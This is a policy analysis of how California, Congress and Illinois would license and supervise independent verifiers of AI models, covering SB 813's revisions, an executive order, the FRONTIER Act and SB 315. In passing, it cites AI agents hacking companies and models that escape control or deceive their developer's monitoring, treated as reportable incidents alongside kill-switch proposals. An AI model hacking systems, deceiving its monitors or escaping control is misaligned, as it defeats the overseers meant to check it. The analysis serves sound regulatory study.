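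The same gap could arise without misconduct. Each MRO's plan would set how long its certificates last, so an MRO could issue a two-year certificate a month before its three-year designation expired. It is also unclear whether the ten-year duty to keep documents would still apply to a body that was no longer an MRO, which is when an investigator would most want them.

These gaps mattered more because a certificate carried legal protection. Suppose an MRO became careless and the Attorney General revoked its designation 13 months later. Under the March text, people injured by its certified models in the meantime could not have recovered damages unless they proved intentional misconduct, and the revocation would not have revived their claims. Revoking early would also have done harm if it ended careful developers' protection, and an Attorney General with only one or two MROs might well have hesitated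 to do it.

### The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 April 2025. The committee's staff sharply criticized the bill's oversight arrangements in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

They objected that the Attorney General could not modify a plan, only accept or reject it. The Attorney General also had to designate at least one MRO, which could have put a lone applicant in a strong position. The text did not stop the office from rejecting a plan and inviting a better one, but an applicant with no competitors could have waited for the office to accept its original plan.

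The Attorney General could well have had few applicants to choose from. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise and other qualifications to become MROs. The staff described Fathom as having "hopes of becoming an MRO". Its interest in the role doesn't show that the role itself is a bad idea, and its year of work on verification may make it a reasonable candidate. But the Attorney General would have struggled to refuse Fathom, or to remove it later, if almost nobody else had applied.

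The staff noted that the bill set no threshold for independence and listed no specific factors for judging it. They added that an applicant could tailor its plan to one segment of the market but, once designated, could certify systems in any segment. An MRO designated on the basis of a plan for hospital software could therefore have certified a frontier model.

The staff found that the bill did not say how the Attorney General would check for grounds for revocation, apart from receiving the self-audit and the annual report. They recorded doubts from several groups about whether the office had the resources for the work and the technical expertise to assess a plan. They also observed that revocation was the only penalty, whatever the MRO had done. Without fines, conditions or suspension, an Attorney General who found a moderate problem would have had to choose between revocation and ignoring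 it.

The analysis also warned of a race to the bottom among MROs competing for clients. In its example of the harm a bad certificate might do, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. At most, the MRO would lose its designation.

### The hearing

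In arguing for private verifiers, McNerney said that simply regulating AI would be difficult or even futile, and that standards bodies could respond to new technology faster than legislation could (hearing transcript, CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2025). Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, said that the bill would create a "race to the top" in which developers earned recognition by showing that they met high standards. More than 20 academics and other experts, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also supported the bill. In a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced in part, they called the bill "nimble" and said that independent experts could write strong standards while remaining accountable to government.

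This argument gives a good reason to move standard-setting out of the legislature. It is a weaker argument about oversight, because an Attorney General who can't keep up with AI well enough to write standards may not keep up well enough to judge the people who write them. When Senator Akilah Weber Pierson asked McNerney why he had chosen the Attorney General, he said the office would oversee governance and accountability and leave technical decisions to the MROs. It would have to build up a committee for the work, probably funded by fees. He called the office "the least bad place to put it" and said he and his colleagues had looked at other bodies without finding a better one.

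That division of labour would suit some of the bill, since lawyers and accountants can find a misleading plan, a conflict of interest or a missing audit file. However, SB 813 also required the Attorney General to judge the rigour of a body's evaluation methods when it applied for a licence, and allowed the office to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. In his answer, McNerney did not explain who would make those judgments. California had no specialist AI regulator. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have created a state body to oversee the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

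Weber Pierson also asked how long a certificate would last. She was thinking of health software that seemed fair at release, but that users found to be biased much later when they checked their own patient data. McNerney replied that a certificate would carry a date and apply to a particular version, and that its validity would depend on how the technology developed. His witness said that the standards should include monitoring after release and incident reporting, but that how decertification would work was still undecided.

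The California Chamber of Commerce wanted MROs to be approved by a body with technical expertise, which it did not think the Attorney General's office had. It also wanted objective criteria in place of phrases such as "significant harm" and "acceptable mitigation of risk". TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, preferred to build on established standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both groups worried that MROs would shut out people from industry, but McNerney told the hearing that he had deliberately included industry experts in them. The bill's supporters and critics apparently disagreed on what "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" meant, and the Attorney General would have had to decide.

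The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the legal protection. They pointed out that a company could already argue in court that it had met an MRO's standards, so good standards would count in its favour without a new defence. If the standards were poor, they saw no reason why injured people should lose their rights. Their argument also implies that mistaken designations by the Attorney General would do less harm without the defence, because courts could correct for them case by case.

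A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity objected to handing a public function to private bodies under such loose instructions. They thought the Attorney General's power to revoke was far too narrow. Without facing revocation, an MRO could mislead the office if it did not do so "materially", break its plan if it did not do so systematically, and certify models that caused repeated harm if no harm was "significant". They also doubted that any organisation in the United States, except perhaps Fathom, could meet the bill's requirements. Some of the qualifiers they disliked serve a purpose, since without them the Attorney General could close an MRO over a clerical error. But the bill offered no lesser penalty for conduct that fell short of those thresholds.

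Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, which gave the bill qualified support, raised a separate concern about oversight of a verifier's decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers, had exceeded its authority when it expelled a firm without adequate government oversight. The Reason Foundation warned that MROs could face similar challenges if they gained enforcement powers without clear limits. The comparison is loose because SB 813's certificates were voluntary, so a developer could do business without one. But the bill gave developers no way to appeal to the Attorney General when an MRO withdrew a certificate, and a developer whose legal protection depended on the certificate might have wanted that option.

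### The May amendments

McNerney accepted the committee's amendments, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2025) list three members as not voting, including Weber Pierson, who had said at the hearing that she was concerned about future harm. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the version that followed on 1 May.

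The Attorney General now had to adopt regulations, with input from stakeholders, that set minimum requirements for plans. The office still could not modify an individual plan, but this was a substantial improvement because it could require fixed certificate lengths or incident reporting, for example, before anybody applied. The regulations also had to include conflict-of-interest rules, with reporting about an MRO's directors, its donors and its income from certification. That reporting would show any gradual loss of independence, although most of the information would still come from the MRO.

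The power to charge fees answered part of the complaint about resources, but its value would have depended on the number of MROs. If a small team of specialists cost $2 million a year and four MROs split the bill, each would owe $500,000 and would presumably pass it on to developers. In a voluntary scheme, some developers would then decide a certificate wasn't worth the price. Fees could also pay for expertise only if the Attorney General could recruit from the same few hundred specialists that MROs and developers wanted to hire.

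The amendments also reduced the harm that a wrong designation could do. They replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut with admissible evidence. Leora Gershenzon of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy welcomed the change but said the presumption would still make cases harder to win. Another amendment clarified that MROs certify particular models and applications, not companies.

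Several problems that the committee's staff had identified remained. The Attorney General still had to designate at least one MRO, each MRO still audited its own independence, and the five grounds for revocation kept their wording. The bill still had no schedule of inspections, no back-checks and no rule about certificates after a revocation. It did let the Attorney General adopt any regulations "necessary to administer" the scheme. The office might have used that power to demand access to audit files or to watch audits in progress, but it could also have continued to rely on annual reports.

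The Appropriations Committee's staff listed the Department of Justice's costs for designating MROs as "unknown, potentially significant", even with the new power to charge fees. On 12 May the committee placed SB 813 on its suspense file, where bills with notable costs wait for a decision, and on 23 May, according to the bill's legislative history, it held the bill without sending it to the full Senate. When SB 813 moved again in 2026, the California Legislature transferred the job of designating MROs from the Attorney General, first to a proposed commission and finally to an existing state agency.

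## What California enacted in 2026

Between January and August 2026, SB 813 named three different licensing authorities in turn, each with a different job. The 2025 bill would have had the Attorney General judge whether a verifier's plan reduced risk enough. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much shorter law on 9 September, chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes. It requires the Government Operations Agency to decide whether a verifier is expert and independent, but doesn't require developers to hire one.

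### From a commission to an agency

In January the bill replaced the Attorney General with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission inside the Government Operations Agency. It also renamed MROs independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to a summary by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, an applicant still submitted a plan, the commission still decided whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", and IVOs still certified models and withdrew certificates. But the bill no longer gave the developer of a certified model a presumption of reasonable care in court. The Senate passed this version 31–7.

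The June version moved the commission to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, a new state agency for business regulation and consumer protection due to open on 1 July. The agency would have had relevant experience, since it took in the department that oversees California's accountants. The commission would now write standards for AI systems itself. Minimum compliance standards would establish whether a system met state law, and advanced safety standards would identify systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would specialise in the advanced standards, so the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "effectively super-auditors" in its July analysis.

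An advanced standard had to cover whether a system achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety and reliability. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, said that under the scheme the state sets outcomes and independent experts verify them. The scheme is close to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, except that developers did not have to take part.

The commission would have had seven members serving four-year terms:

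- one from an AI business with more than 100 workers
- one from an AI business with fewer than 100
- an academic who had researched AI safety
- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers
- the president of the California Board of Accountancy
- the Attorney General

The last two members could send someone in their place. The governor would have appointed the other five. Encode, an advocacy group, objected to that, and the committee gave the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. It also gave the accountancy board president's seat to a practising accountant with experience checking AI and other technology systems.

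The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to evaluate standards, audit methods and risk assessments for health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or binding. If they were binding, it expected the commission to follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which gives the public notice of proposed rules and a chance to comment.

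In response to the objection, the committee's staff suggested that McNerney build more staff capacity into the commission, perhaps by tying it more closely to its parent agency, or have working groups develop individual standards and make recommendations to the full commission. They also suggested adopting the resulting standards through the Administrative Procedure Act.

The Chamber's objection is sound when applied to writing standards, because hospital software and frontier models need different specialists and the June text did not provide for staff. It is weaker when applied to supervising verifiers, because detecting a verifier's hidden conflict of interest takes much the same skills in every sector. Judging a verifier's tests does require specialists, but a commission can hire or borrow them.

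The Legislature kept the working groups and dropped the commission. According to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, later amendments also removed the two tiers of standards, a programme of voluntary pilots, and the duty to write standards for AI systems. The Senate voted 37–0 on 30 August to accept the Assembly's changes.

The law requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The groups help identify standards and develop criteria and procedures, but the law gives them no part in judging individual applicants. For example, a group might agree that anyone who tests for biological misuse needs laboratory experience, but the agency would still have to read Oxbow's application and decide whether its testers had enough of it.

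The groups also let company engineers help write the rules for the people who will examine their employers. Requiring the groups to include rival companies gives some protection, since each company has a reason to resist rules that favour another. But the rivals share an interest in lenient verifiers, so most of the opposition to weak rules would have to come from the safety experts.

### Getting designated

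The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its application requirements. Every applicant must supply its qualifications, information that addresses the agency's criteria, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. The last requirement is an improvement on the 2025 bill, which lacked it. If Oxbow lists a virologist on its staff, the agency can ask for the employment contract before it decides.

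In writing its criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an IVO:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- employs or otherwise engages people with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- stays independent of the party it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it

The agency can add to these criteria. It might need to, because the law applies them to an AI system "in operation", but much of the most important testing of frontier models takes place before release.

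An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This stops a developer from promising a bonus for a pass, but an IVO could still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

An earlier draft was stricter, defining an IVO as a body without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party being assessed. The enacted law moved independence from the definition to the criteria and left out the word "financial". Suppose Oxbow earns $3 million of its $4 million income from one developer, all in flat fees at market rates. The draft would probably have disqualified Oxbow from assessing that developer. Under the enacted law, Oxbow must ensure that its financial relationships "do not impact" its judgment, and the agency would need some way to tell whether they do. An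 auditor may be biased without knowing it, so the agency may find no evidence of bias. But the stricter rule might have disqualified most evaluators, because the field has so few large clients.

The law does not specify who at the agency decides on an application, how long they have, or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. Like the 2025 bill, it does not limit a designation to the kind of system the applicant knows, though the agency could set such limits.

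### Suspension, termination and the annual report

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. They have to provide for considering six matters:

- failures to adhere to appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to maintain adequate documentation
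- conduct that reasonably calls into question the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

These are looser than the 2025 bill's grounds for revocation, and in some ways better. The agency can suspend an IVO for a moderate problem, without having to show that the IVO departed from a plan "systematically". The fifth matter would let it act against poor testing before anyone gets hurt. The June version omitted cybersecurity, which should be included because an IVO may have access to unreleased models and records of how to defeat their safeguards.

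However, the law does not specify how serious any of these problems must be. The agency has to decide, for instance, whether one missing file calls for a warning, a suspension or nothing. An IVO that loses its designation might argue that the agency should have adopted these procedures as formal regulations. The January version expressly gave the agency power to adopt regulations, but the enacted law does not, and it does not mention the Administrative Procedure Act.

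| | 2025 bill after its May amendments | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency |
| What an applicant must show | A plan that ensures acceptable mitigation of risk | Expertise, control of conflicts, independence |
| Length of designation | Three years, renewable | No fixed term |
| What the yearly report covers | Certified developers, aggregated results, remedial measures and wider risks | Methods, and changes to governance, funding or the application |
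| Harm by a certified model | Ground for revocation | Not listed |
| Penalties | Revocation | Suspension or termination |
| Effect in a lawsuit | Presumption of reasonable care | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The lack of a fixed term may matter more than anything else in the table, because a designation under the 2026 law continues until someone ends it. The law sets no schedule for reviewing each IVO's performance. It requires the agency to review its own criteria "regularly", but does not say whether existing IVOs must meet the revised version. An IVO designated in 2027 could still be using its 2027 tests in 2031. The agency could probably deal with this by treating outdated tests as a failure to follow appropriate standards, or by writing a renewal date into its requirements, but the law does not require it to do either.

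Dropping harm as a ground for removal is easier to defend. One serious incident is weak evidence against a verifier, as the arithmetic on 60 certifications showed, and the agency can still examine an IVO's competence after an incident. But the law does not require IVOs to report incidents or near misses to the agency, so the agency may not learn of one that stays out of the news.

An IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must include summaries of its standards and methods, any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and any changes to the information in its application. The law does not require the report to name clients, count audits or give results, so an IVO that passed every model it examined that year could file the same report as one that examined none.

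An IVO may redact documents that it submits under this requirement to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. This applies to the submitted documents as well as the public versions, so the agency may receive redacted copies. Any published version must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for them allow. The IVO must keep the redacted information for five years, but the law gives the agency no express right to see it.

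Terminating a designation would have a limited effect on the IVO's past work. The law creates no certificates for AI models, so there are none to cancel. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed "a standard identified under this chapter" counts as relevant evidence. Because this rule depends on the standard and not the auditor's current status, an old audit would presumably remain relevant after the IVO lost its designation, though a plaintiff could point out why the agency terminated it. Treating audits as evidence removes most of the danger that a bad verifier would block injured people's claims, the main worry about the 2025 bill. It also means developers lose little when they choose not to use an IVO.

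### The registry for other auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers auditors who assess AI systems for compliance with state law, whether or not they seek designation. Newsom signed it in the same month as SB 813. These auditors must register once the registry opens, which must happen by January 2029. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The standards grew out of a 2025 version of the bill, under which auditors would "enroll" with the state. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version described rules against conflicts of interest and misconduct by enrolled auditors.

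For frontier AI, this should cover a firm that checks whether a developer has followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It less clearly covers a team that a developer hires to test whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, because the team may be measuring a danger without auditing anything state law requires.

SB 813 seems to let such teams register with the agency as IVOs, because registration does not require them to carry out compliance audits. But it also requires an IVO to be an "AI auditor", which it defines as someone who conducts compliance audits on behalf of a third party. The agency will have to resolve this if it wants groups such as METR to apply.

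In the June version of SB 813, the commission would have written procedures for suspending or terminating any AI auditor's registration. The enacted version limits those procedures to IVOs, which leaves the removal of other auditors to AB 1405. A verifier can therefore be both a designated IVO and a registered auditor, and SB 813 does not make losing one status affect the other. If the agency terminated Oxbow's designation for careless testing, Oxbow could still be a registered auditor unless the agency also had grounds to remove it from the registry. The Government Operations Agency runs both schemes, so it can see when a verifier has lost one status but kept the other.

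The June draft of SB 813 listed accountants, separately from other AI auditors, among the people the commission could consult, and the committee's amendments reserved a seat for one. The enacted law does not mention accountants, but it requires the agency to align its procedures with existing professional audit standards where practicable. This should help accounting firms that already follow those standards.

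That provision also addresses part of an objection from TechNet, a technology trade association. TechNet pointed to a similar IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that companies would face conflicting sets of best practices. Even within California, two bills on companion chatbots that were before the Legislature in July would have had the Attorney General write professional standards for a different group of auditors. Under the enacted law, the agency should accept reports that auditors prepared for substantially similar requirements, as long as the reports also meet its own. This saves money, but the agency would rely partly on another regulator's supervision of the auditors.

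### The September order

On 18 September, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom shortened the agency's deadlines through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cited AI agents that had hacked other companies and apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to make biological weapons.

The order sets two deadlines. By 1 May 2027, the agency must complete its work under section 8898.1 of the Government Code, which is SB 813's list of application requirements, criteria and procedures for IVOs, and post the results. By 1 December 2027, it must complete its initial duties under section 11549.82, which deals with AB 1405's auditor registry, and begin the follow-up work in the same section. Some reports gave the registry's new date as May and others as December, but the May deadline is for the IVO work.

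The May date is eight months ahead of the statutory deadline, and the December date is about a year ahead. Neither date requires the state to designate anyone, so California could meet both and still have no IVO. The December date probably does not change when auditors must register, because an executive order directs state agencies, while the statute sets the duties of private auditors. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so an applicant could not sue if the agency was late.

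SB 813 appropriates no money and provides no staff to carry out the order, and the enacted version omits the January version's power to charge applicants and IVOs fees. The January fiscal note doesn't help estimate the cost. It repeated the 2025 estimate for the Department of Justice, which was no longer responsible for the work, and gave no estimate for the Government Operations Agency. Its one precise figure was about $10,500 to staff a courtroom for a day.

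The order also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November on whether California should:

- require large frontier developers to have IVOs onsite for periodic audits and evaluations
- require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works
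- extend incident reporting to cases in which developers lose control of a model

As the order describes it, an IVO would decide whether the standards for checking a developer's filings were adequate. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, wanted the government to decide what results verifiers must achieve. If an IVO chooses its own standard, the agency can confirm that the IVO followed it and still not know whether the filings were any good.

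On 23 September, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named Hadfield as one of four advisers. The others were Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

### The November recommendations

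The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, the day it was due. Newsom publicly released the recommendations on 18 November. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) relays Anadolu Agency's account of the report.

The main recommendation is to make verification compulsory. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. This divides the work between the state and the IVOs more clearly than the order does.

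Unredacted findings would also give the agency most of what SB 813's annual report leaves out. The agency could see which problems an IVO had found, how it had tested for them and whether it had softened its conclusions. Anthropic had proposed something similar in June, in a policy framework that the Assembly committee quoted at length. Its evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate, which would also leave a record of their work that others could check.

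According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to maintain enough independence or technical expertise. Revocation would matter far more than under SB 813, where designation is voluntary and losing it means losing a mark of quality. Because the licence would be compulsory, an IVO that lost it would lose its clients, who would need a replacement to comply with the law. California would need rules on how long a developer could continue without an IVO and whether the next IVO had to repeat the tests.

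The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to IVOs, so that developers would no longer choose their own IVOs. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. An IVO that got its assignments from the state would have less reason to please the company it examined, even if that company still paid the fee.

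Having the state assign IVOs to developers could also help the agency judge the IVOs. When developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers' records are hard to compare because their clients differ. Suppose the state rotates three IVOs among six large developers, each of which needs an assessment every six months. After 18 months, every IVO has examined every developer. If one IVO found nothing at four companies where the other two both found serious problems, the agency would have a good reason to look at that IVO's files. The comparison would be rough because models change a lot in six months, but the agency could make it without testing any models itself.

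If the state assigned IVOs, developers could no longer reward one for being faster or cheaper, which was much of the point of regulatory markets. The state would also be responsible for each match, and an official might send a weak IVO to examine the most dangerous model, which is the mistake the scheme exists to prevent.

The governor's headline recommendations do not include the order's proposal to place IVOs onsite. Testing at every stage of development would still be difficult without some kind of lasting presence. Verifiers who spend months alongside a developer's staff learn more about its systems, but they also risk coming to see problems the way the staff do.

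Wider incident reporting would also give the agency some evidence about outcomes. The recommendations would widen the range of incidents that developers must report and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. The agency could then check whether an IVO had recently approved the safeguards that failed. Several reports involving the same IVO would justify a back-check, though a single report would prove little about it.

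Under its emergency powers, the state could order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could challenge it in court. Some of the evidence for such an order would presumably come from IVOs, so a careless IVO could help cause an unnecessary shutdown or leave officials without grounds for a necessary one.

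The report recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, and none would go to the agency supervising the auditors. If AI companies paid auditors $20 million a year, a 5 per cent surcharge would raise $1 million. The agency might still benefit if it could run back-checks on CalCompute.

None of this is binding unless the Legislature acts, and members can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will be in office when the order's deadlines arrive and could change or withdraw the order. SB 813's deadline of 1 January 2028 would still apply.

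## A federal licence for AI auditors, and Illinois audits without one

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a compulsory licence for AI auditors, an idea California is still considering. They released the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June 2026, and in July they moved its auditing rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Illinois enacted SB 315 the same month. It requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but relies on existing auditing standards instead of a licence.

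### From the June draft to the July bill

The June draft gave the job of licensing IVOs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed its duties. CAISI would:

- set qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice for IVOs
- receive and review the results of their audits
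- refer problems to the Attorney General or another federal agency
- publish periodic reports on the combined findings
- suspend, revoke or otherwise discipline IVOs that broke the rules

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* says CAISI could revoke a licence for material failures of independence, obsolete methods or non-compliance. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. CAISI's current budget is $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft also let CAISI charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

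The bill that followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), replaced CAISI with an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. It authorises no money for licensing and sets no special pay rules, and its only fees cover the cost of a register of developers. Congress could fund the office separately, but on its own the July bill gives the licensing authority a harder job than California's agency has and no obvious way to hire people who can do it.

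The July bill also requires fewer companies to hire a licensed IVO. The June draft covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The July bill covers "very large" developers, which over the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller frontier developers need only an annual audit by an unlicensed third party, much as in Illinois.

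### Getting the licence

The Under Secretary would have to write licensing rules, with public notice and comment, within 180 days of enactment. An applicant would submit a plan covering its test methods, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, its staff's qualifications, and any subcontractors. The plan would also have to explain how the applicant would keep its methods up to date, which California's 2025 bill did not require.

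The conflict-of-interest rules would require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue, and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The developer would still choose its IVO. The rules would have to settle how an organisation can show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" if all its clients are AI companies.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines these levels as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas California's 2025 bill left its own standard undefined. A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage.

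This definition asks verifiers to weigh benefits, which has little to do with testing safety. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that does $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. One IVO thinks the model is worth $5 billion a year to the economy, and the other thinks it is worth $50 billion. The first should fail the developer and the second should pass it, although they agree about everything they tested. An Under Secretary who saw only the verdicts might wrongly conclude that one IVO had tested carelessly.

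The rules must also provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, to advise on granting and revoking licences. The panels resemble the expert group that Hadfield and Clark proposed for biological weapons, and they may be the only technical help the Under Secretary gets.

### What the licensing authority would read

An IVO would have to report on each client at least every six months, and send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Each report would cover:

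- the scope, the methods and the materials reviewed
- any limits on the IVO's access
- every deficiency it found
- the corrective actions it recommends

The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO would have seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The developer would have to send this opinion to the Under Secretary, who could also ask to see the unredacted report and its supporting material.

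Unlike California's annual reports, which need not give any results, the federal reports would contain evidence about every job. If Oxbow had two very large clients, the Under Secretary would receive at least four reports a year. Suppose Oxbow recommends a stronger safeguard in each report and then, three weeks later, accepts the developer's promise to study the problem instead. One such retreat might be reasonable, but four in a row would suggest that Oxbow gives way to pressure from its clients.

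The Under Secretary could also compare audit reports with what happened afterwards. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. These need not hurt anyone, but biological misuse is reportable only if it causes harm, as under SB 53. If Oxbow approved a developer's monitoring in January and a model deceived it in March, the Under Secretary would have a good reason to reopen the January work.

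The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, a power that both California designs lack. The bill does not require a different IVO to do the work, but the Under Secretary would presumably want one.

An IVO must also report within seven days if it determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. This would be the quickest way for the Under Secretary to learn that an approved safeguard had failed, but it depends on verifiers admitting their mistakes. The duty begins only when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so an IVO could avoid reporting by not rechecking its findings.

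### Mandatory revocation

The June draft would have let CAISI choose between suspension, revocation and other discipline. The July bill instead requires the Under Secretary to list findings that mandate revocation, including six that the bill specifies. Five closely follow the grounds in California's 2025 bill: a misleading plan, a material departure from the plan, lost independence, obsolete methods, and verified models that fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. The sixth, failure to comply with the bill's section on verification, is new and very broad. Read literally, it would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence because an IVO filed a report one day late. The rules must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which probably leaves room for a warning. If the rules don't allow warnings, an Under Secretary with few licensed IVOs would be tempted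 never to find that one had violated the verification section.

The ground that covers failures in verified models is better than its Californian counterpart, which depended on significant harm, because the Under Secretary could act on a back-check that exposed poor safeguards before anyone was hurt. The bill also protects an IVO if its own work was sound and it identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This would give IVOs a reason to report problems in writing. They might also pad their reports with recommendations so they could point to one later, as some doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

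The protection doesn't extend to an IVO whose original assessment was poor. If Oxbow discovers in March that its January tests missed something obvious, it could lose its licence by reporting this honestly but might keep it by staying quiet. The rules could reduce this problem by treating errors that an IVO promptly corrects itself more leniently than errors that somebody else uncovers.

A licensed IVO such as Oxbow would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm by a model it assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity makes it easier to attract verifiers, since liability for one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But it also removes a check on bad verifiers, and the bill's fines apply to developers, not IVOs. The government would therefore have to discipline verifiers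 almost entirely through licensing.

Immunity depends on whether the IVO was licensed when it made the assessment, so it would survive a later revocation. The bill does not create certificates for models or cancel a removed IVO's old reports, though the Under Secretary could order new assessments to check those reports. The bill also doesn't say how long a developer may take to replace a removed IVO. A very large developer must retain a licensed one, and each day of violation can cost up to $1 million. If the Under Secretary revoked Oxbow's licence, its clients could be breaking the law the next day. The rules could set a grace period. Without one, the Under Secretary would be under heavy pressure to keep a bad IVO.

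Fathom (2026), SB 813's sponsor, praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke their licences, but wanted more tools for pushing companies to close gaps early. The July bill requires a developer to respond to an IVO's recommendations but not to adopt them, so a developer that filed its paperwork on time could refuse every one without being fined. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

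### Illinois and the unlicensed audit

Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version that the Illinois legislature passed requires each developer to hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including by following its own safety framework. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have access to all the material it reasonably needs. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls, explains the method, names the staff involved and discloses their conflicts of interest.

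The committee's account includes no licence, no register and no procedure for removing an auditor. The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the audit reports, and developers must publish summaries. Illinois officials would therefore have more evidence about auditors' work than California's agency would, but no licence to revoke if the work was poor.

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" means much less for frontier AI than for financial auditing, where accountants have written standards and state boards can discipline those who break them. As business groups complained in California, frontier AI auditors have no professional standards. If an accounting firm did an Illinois audit, its licensing board might provide some oversight, but a specialist evaluation group would have no such board.

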